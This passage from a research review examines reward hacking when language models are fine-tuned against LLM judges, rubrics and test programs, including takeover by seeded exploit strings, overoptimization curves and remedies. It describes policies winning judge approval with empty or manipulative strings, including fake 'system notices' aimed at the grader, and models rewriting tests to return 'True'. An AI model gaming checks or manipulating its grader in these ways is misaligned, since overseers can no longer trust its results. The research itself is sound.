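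Huang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two judges on empty symbols, 29.5% against 23.6%, but their figures are averages over several strings. The acceptance rate for a single string can differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points, and a policy needs only one string that works.

### When the takeover begins

For the first string to take off in each run, the onset step *t* fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to exposure. The fitted line is

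$$t\approx 281\,x^{-1.03}$$

which puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. If a string collected rewards at its starting rate, it would have about 280 by onset in either case. The actual counts ranged from 234 to 804, because strings spread somewhat before they reached the threshold. The 1/*p* waiting time of the simple model has the same form.

Lyu and colleagues then used the line to make predictions before training six new policies. Each policy had only two seeded strings, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different winner from either the acceptance rate or the frequency. In the table, an "authority claim" is a statement that an advanced algorithm has found the answer correct, a "proof claim" is a statement that theorems prove it correct, and a "system notice"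 is text written to look like an instruction to the grader.

| Seeded strings and their exposures | Predicted onset (90% range) | First onset | Later onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim 3.33, proof claim 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | authority claim, 60 | none |
| Authority claim 3.37, proof claim 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | authority claim, 50 | proof claim, 70 |
| "{" 4.33, "Thought process:" 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 50 |
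| "{" 4.55, "Thought process:" 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 170 |
| Proof claim 3.23, system notice 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | proof claim, 60 | none |
| Proof claim 3.66, system notice 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | proof claim, 50 | none |

The string with the higher exposure won every time, and its takeover began within the predicted range. All six onsets came earlier than the central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the line is better for ranking strings than for predicting when they take over. The ranges are also wide, with the upper end about 3.5 times the lower.

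The line describes only strings that took off, so it doesn't predict whether a weak string ever will. Seeded strings tended to fade from the policy's answers unless the judge rewarded them. No string with an exposure below 1.92 took off first in any run. At that exposure, rewarded copies make up 0.75% of all answers. The percentage is probably the better guide for other batch sizes, since each update averages over the batch.

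Blocking a known string delays the takeover only briefly. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one string, as a developer might after discovering an exploit. All four policies still found another string that worked. In the two runs where the rule blocked the string that had taken over before, the takeover began only 10 and 20 steps later than it previously had.

### Why only hard prompts led to a takeover

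All 12 runs with an onset used hard problems. On easy ones, strings with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat. The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a credit of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If an empty string is the only accepted answer in its group of eight, *q* is 0.125 and the credit is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, *q* is 0.75 and the credit is only 0.54. Early in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer earns about 2.6 times as much credit on a hard problem as on an easy one.

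The string also loses credit whenever the judge rejects it. Its average credit per attempt is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the string more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. Take a string that the judge accepts half the time. With *q* at 0.20 the value is +0.75, and with *q* at 0.65 it is −0.31. On easy problems, training therefore makes this string rarer, because ordinary attempts succeed more often. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that multiplies this average credit by the string's starting frequency, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

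Prime Intellect's "silver" runs seem to contradict this, because the hidden word spread quickly even when every answer passed the visible check. But "silver" earned a bonus on top of a passing score, while an empty answer to a mathematics problem can at best tie with a correct one. The empty answer therefore has an advantage only where correct answers are scarce.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, which weakens the comparison. Lyu and colleagues still find the gap in credit when they look at problems from only one dataset, but they didn't repeat the training that way. They calculate that even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an accepted string would earn about twice as much credit on hard problems as on easy ones.

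### One string displaces another

The first string to take off can later be replaced by another. In three of the six runs with two seeded strings, the other string had its onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. "Thought process:" replaced "{" this way in both runs with that pair, even though its exposure before training was at most about a third of that of "{".

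The average-credit formula explains the order. The judge in those two runs accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, while it accepted about 22% of the starting policy's answers. At first, both strings had acceptance rates far above the group average, and "{" grew faster because the policy wrote it about four times as often. Once nearly every answer was "{", the group average approached 69%. The rate for "Thought process:" was still above that average, so it kept growing at the expense of "{".

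The same change makes the policy unlikely to return to real answers. An honest attempt at these problems succeeds perhaps one time in five. That is about average at the start of the run, but far below average once the judge accepts 69% of the other answers in the group. Training then pushes the policy away from solving problems, even though a correct solution would still earn the full point.

A second takeover also requires that the policy still occasionally writes the string that the judge accepts more often. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the proof claim on 90% of problems and the authority claim on 61%. But the proof claim disappeared from the policy's answers before it could take over, and the authority claim remained dominant. Exposure before training predicts only which string takes over first. Across all of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, six runs had a later takeover,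 and in each of them the judge accepted the later string more often than the earlier one.

### Takeovers without seeding

Seeding is the main limitation of these results. None of the three unseeded control runs reached onset within 300 steps. Another unseeded run, against the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, produced only five empty or manipulative answers out of 76,800. Even if a judge accepted every such answer, exposure at their natural frequency would be below 0.03. At that exposure, the fitted line would put onset beyond step 10,000, although such a long extrapolation means little.

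Yet the runs of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues collapsed without seeding. Zhao and colleagues' policy generated only about 120,000 answers in its whole run. Both studies started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, while Lyu and colleagues used a smaller model already trained to follow instructions. Base models may stop after an opening phrase more often than instruction-trained models do, but neither of the earlier studies reports how often its starting policy did this, so nobody has tested whether exposure would have predicted those collapses. Lyu and colleagues' runs also had no KL penalty, so they don't show how one would change the timing.

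Fine-tuning data can contain exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks it. The judge is a program, and a policy that rewrites the test to return "True" passes without solving the puzzle. For the gold score, the researchers checked the solution against the original puzzle.

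The example solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The filter kept every example that passed the test, as is common practice, including the cheats, which made up about 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%).

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, and several of the others did so after it, some within 100 steps. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose from near zero to peaks between 80% and 90%. As cheating spread, some models stopped improving at the real puzzle, and others stopped finding solutions they could find before.

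The data affected models differently. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats, cheating began latest with 5%. This fits the idea that a more common exploit takes off sooner. It doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, unless it learned the cheat less readily from the examples. One could test this by counting how often each fine-tuned model cheated before reinforcement learning, with enough samples to detect rare cases.

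The examples also influenced which exploit the policy used. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without the examples, always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model. Cheating stayed near zero, and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles.

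## When the judge's score and quality separate: medical and science runs

An empty answer is worthless however often a judge accepts it. Extra length is different, because it can improve an answer up to a point. Suppose that the quality of an answer with *L* words is

$$Q(L)=3L-0.005L^2$$

and that the judge measures quality correctly but adds one point per word, so that its score is

$$J(L)=4L-0.005L^2$$

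Quality peaks at 300 words and the judge's score at 400.

| Words | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 350 |
| 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 300 | 450 | 750 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 |

As training lengthens the answers from 100 words to 300, both the judge's score and the quality score rise. Between 300 and 400 words, the judge's score rises by 50 points while quality falls by 50, back to its level at 200 words. The judge's bias stays the same throughout. The gap between the scores grows from the first extra word, but they count as separate only once quality stops rising. In the CHERRL paper, Wang and colleagues define reward hacking similarly, as growth in the bias while the true reward is flat or falling. A KL penalty strong enough to keep answers under 300 words would prevent the separation but leave the judge biased.

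### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which they first posted in 2022, measured this pattern for learned reward models. A fixed gold reward model took the place of human annotators. It labeled the data for a proxy reward model, and the policy trained against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

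$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where *R* is the gain in gold score, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e<sup>α/β−1</sup>. The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back at its starting value at about 403.

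The constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data. A post summarizing the work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, adds that a KL penalty didn't change the gold score reached at a given distance. So the penalty in that setting only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve.

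The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact form is uncertain. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

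### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation with rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge.

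The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% in both subjects. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts were not used in training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. They then calculated what share of these new credits the whole panel rejected:

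$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,X_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

For criterion *k* of prompt *i*, *w* is its weight in the rubric, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *X* is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine against the weak judge, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

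The share of new credits that the panel rejects can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose that the panel rejects 39 of 100 new credits. If real improvement slows and a later interval brings 39 rejected credits but only 21 others, the rejected share rises to 65%. Whether the judge makes more mistakes or real improvement slows, a smaller share of the policy's gains is genuine.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 rejected credits by the judge's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the answer only implied the required statement or left out its explanation. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer gave a related idea or only touched on the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three mistakes were nearly the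 same for both and hardly changed during training. This looks like a gradual drift, unlike the cases where one string suddenly spread and empty answers took over.

The table shows two gold scores, both in percent. The HealthBench columns cover the medical runs, and GPT-4.1 graded those answers on 1,000 fixed prompts. The panel columns cover the weak-judge runs and count a criterion only if all three panel members accept it.

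| Step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge | Panel, medicine | Panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 35.3 |

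With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The loss is 25% in the paper's text but 19% when calculated from its figures.) The panel's score leveled off slightly later, while the training judge's score kept rising until the run ended or nearly ended. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level.

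These declines are small. The final policies still scored well above the starting model on both measures, and each setting had only one training run. The medical decline is more believable because it appears in two tests with different graders.

### What the strong judge didn't prevent

The run with the strong judge looks good by these measures, but Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

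| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this pattern. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style feature, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

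The largest increase was for criteria that call for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, where satisfaction rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Training on rubrics can therefore teach a policy to add the stock caveats discussed earlier.

Average answer length also rose, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. On HealthBench prompts, which call for somewhat different answers, the growth was smaller, and Mahmoud and colleagues report it in finer steps:

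| Step | Average characters | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,067 | 21.2% |
| 25 | 2,247 | 22.1% |
| 75 | 2,692 | 25.2% |
| 175 | 3,037 | 27.8% |
| 275 | 3,254 | 30.0% |
| 375 | 3,400 | 31.4% |
| Last | 3,444 | 30.8% |

Answers grew longer from the start, with 45% of the growth in the first 75 steps and about 63% by step 150. The growth then slowed steadily, much like the simple model's curve for length under a KL penalty. Scores rose during the early growth, but by the end they had stopped rising, while answers were still getting slightly longer.

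The answers also made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Answers to hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared each answer with the average for the same prompt across checkpoints. Relative to that average, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation between satisfying these criteria and the share of claims that were incorrect was close to zero.

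The answers therefore seem to have more errors mainly because they contain more claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer that grows from 20 claims to 55 goes from 2 errors to 5.5 on average. Under these rubrics, the added claims can earn points, but few criteria would deduct points for the added errors.

The 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions for the comparison. Judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts the trained policy's style at a disadvantage. The preference for the starting model was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where answers had grown less. Among prompts where the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric, the majority judging without the rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of HealthBench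 prompts and 82% of RubricHub prompts.

### Adding up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much larger drop in quality and attributes it to how rubrics add up points. In its experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's medical questions for 300 steps without a KL penalty and with a different judge, Doubao-mini.

The study scored the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage uses the criteria written for each prompt and resembles the training reward. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so a difference between graders can't explain the opposite trends. The rising HealthBench score in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run may also reflect better coverage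 more than better advice.

When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria. One criterion was that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a policy can make up for missing the most important one by satisfying easier ones. With ten one-point criteria, an answer that gets everything right except the decision to send a patient to the emergency room still scores 90%. The study tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording alone.

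The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the example with ten criteria, two groups of five would cut the score from 90% to 50%. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. But appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and grouping the original criteria without the added conditions recovered only a third of the loss, so adding up points is probably only part of the cause.

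The study argues that length didn't cause the loss, because shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. But the trained policy's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, so the shortened ones were still more than twice as long. The test therefore can't rule out a large effect of length.

### Templates and a falling gold score

*Rubric Dropout* followed the separation between the judge's score and quality for longer. Its main runs trained Qwen3-8B for at least 600 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and RubricHub's medical and science questions as training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score on questions from other datasets.

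On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. It then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The gold score fell more steeply on ResearchQA, a test with research questions from many fields, dropping from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600.

Late in training, much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit, so plotting answer length should have revealed the problem without a gold judge.

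Some rubrics directly encourage this style. One medical question asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Its rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", another requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a numbered list of anatomical factors. Two criteria reward brevity or focus, but the rest reward additional content or structure.

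The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The reward becomes

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in S} w_j}$$

where *S* is the set of criteria that stay in at that step, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. All answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, since GRPO compares them with one another. A template that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing.

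The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be noise. The largest was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, slightly below the run with the full rubric. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are more convincing, though they also come from single runs.

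In science, the improvement was also largest on the criteria that a template would do least to satisfy. When trained with half the criteria dropped, the largest policy satisfied 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison at step 600, compared with 41.9% when trained on the full rubric. For criteria that asked for an example, the figures were 63.4% and 59.5%.

Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline and hardly changed the peak. Stopping the largest policy's full-rubric runs at their peaks would have given 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, better than the late average of any dropout run. Picking the best of many checkpoints exaggerates these peaks somewhat, but in science the difference is about 10 points.

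Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in different words, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%. This improved the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping them separately, but the 2.8 comes from the second of two pairs of runs, and in the first pair the block version scored 1.1 points lower.

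### How far to trust the gold score

*Rubric Dropout* argues that a constant bias in the gold judge can't make the score rise early in training and fall later. In the worked example, a gold judge that adds 100 points to every answer raises the whole quality curve, but the peak stays at 300 words.

A bias that depends on the answer can move the peak in the gold judge's score. If the judge deducts half a point per word, its score becomes 2.5*L* − 0.005*L*² and peaks at 250 words, while quality is still rising. If it adds half a point per word, the peak moves to 350, and the separation appears to begin later than it does. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its curves can't rule out such a bias and cites the templates as further evidence. The templates are persuasive evidence for the science run, where answers had become long and repetitive, but less persuasive for the smaller decline in medicine.

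The evidence is also less independent than the number of runs suggests. The paper by Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* both come largely from researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI systems, and they share one author. In both, the separation was clearest with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and RubricHub rubrics. A similar result with a stronger judge and rubrics from another source would be more convincing.

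*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a partial check, with different judges and three training runs per setting. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers when they saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, where the study used a different dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so the judges disagreed sharply on whether training improved or harmed the answers. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model.

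Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

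By this measure, the panel members were hardly better than the strong training judge, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The difference between the weak and strong judges is harder to dismiss. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and the panel members and both judges could do worse on answers from a policy trained to satisfy a rubric.

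### A search agent with known answers

A gold score can avoid this problem when the questions have known answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. The gold score was exact match, the share of test questions on which the model gave the known answer.

A program computed the reward without an AI judge. It added points for word overlap with the correct answer and for using words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for making many searches, repeating searches and writing invalid commands. Because the program summed these parts, the model could earn points for good search behavior even when its answer was wrong.

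Reward and accuracy probably began to separate between steps 500 and 1,000 of Verma's run. In the accompanying timeline, average exact match fell from about 26.8% to 19.9% between those steps while the reward was still high. Verma writes that the two separated at step 1,302, but that step marks a later collapse, in which answers became so long that the program cut them off. Doubling the maximum length helped only briefly, and the collapse returned by step 1,416.

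Verma then changed the reward to

$$r=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,a$$

where *F* is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, *a* is the sum of the points and penalties for search behavior, and σ is the logistic function. A completely wrong answer gets no points for its search behavior, while a fully correct one gets 73% of them. Like the groups in ProRubric, this stops easy points from making up for a missed essential. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped, though this is one developer's account of a single project.

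### When to stop training

Stopping at the peak of the gold score requires computing that score during training, which can be expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The same policy then computes how probable these answers are with and without the rubric. With *ℓ* as the average log probability per token, *x* as the prompt and *C* as the rubric, the gap is

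$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

If the answers average −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.85 without it, the gap is −0.25. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it can read the rubric.

The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because the panel rates them much higher than the ordinary answers. In the weak-judge medical run, they scored between 75% and 83% throughout training, while the ordinary answers never exceeded 38%. When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the judge's score is still rising.

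In all four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and their peaks were at most 100 steps apart. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies trained on medicine with the weak judge, the peaks fell on the same checkpoint. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Across these three policies, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below its peak. Stopping at the peak of the training judge's score would have given a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below its peak, which is still a small loss.

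A developer can recognize the peak only after training past it, so the method requires saved checkpoints. It also can't detect flaws in the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric. If the rubric rewards bloated answers, the policy will also write bloated answers when given the rubric.

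*EvalStop* (2026) compared two ways of detecting reward hacking in RLHF jobs. Checking whether the training loss had leveled off caught only 38.3% of the jobs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Regular evaluations outside the training reward wrongly stopped only 1.5% of the healthy jobs, and 98.3% of their alarms were correct. The choice of metric still matters, because coverage and appropriateness would have led to opposite decisions in the medical run described above.

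*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains in rounds and stops when the new policy beats the previous one in fewer than 60% of validation comparisons. This happened in the fourth round, so the developers kept the policy from the third. If the judge in these comparisons favors length, answers that get longer each round could keep the win rate high and delay the stop.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training instead of stopping it. The reward model scores answers along three learned dimensions, and a monitor tracks how much each contributes to the variation among answers. If the contributions change from a third each to 80%, 10% and 10%, the KL divergence from the original mix is about 0.46. When this divergence exceeds a set threshold, the method gives less weight to the dominant dimension and strengthens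 the KL penalty.

The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, with answers averaging 1,600 characters. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size reached 41.9%, with answers averaging 1,893 characters. The first method also normalizes each dimension separately, so this comparison doesn't isolate the monitor's effect.

Developers can also count how often the judge gives every answer to a prompt full credit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained policies on RubricHub data and found that after 600 steps, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer rank the answers in those groups. It also found answers that gained credit by claiming to be correct, much like the self-praise planted in CHERRL. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, the average training reward was 98% over steps 400 to 600. When rewards are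 this close to the maximum, the remaining differences may be mostly judge errors, and GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by the standard deviation.
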